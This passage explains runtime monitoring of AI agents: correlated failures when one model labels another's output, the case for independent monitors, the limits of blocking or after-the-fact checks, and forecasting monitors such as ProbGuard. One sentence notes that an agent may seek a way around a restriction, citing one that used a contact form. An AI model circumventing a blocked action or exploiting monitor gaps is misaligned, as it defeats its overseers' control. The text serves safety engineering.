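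A second language model used as the labeller may not catch the first one's errors. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately developed programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on 1% of those and never on the rest. Each fails once in 10,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million inputs, but they actually do so once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety monitors as independent of the main control system as possible. A simple automaton that reads the payment system's records is more independent than another model reading the conversation.

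If the monitor checks actions only after they happen, it reports a violation too late to prevent the harm. Blocking an action is also risky, because a patient may need the dose and the controller may behave unpredictably in a situation that was rare in training. An agent may also look for a way around a restriction, as the one that used the contact form did. The monitor therefore has to keep following the run after it blocks an action.

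Finally, a monitor's verdict covers only the past, and the automaton does not indicate how likely a violation is at the next step. Some monitors add a forecast. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a probabilistic one for language-model agents, and the conformal method of Lindemann and colleagues predicts whether a run in progress will break a rule. Such methods must learn from earlier runs, so their forecasts are reliable only as long as the current run resembles those.
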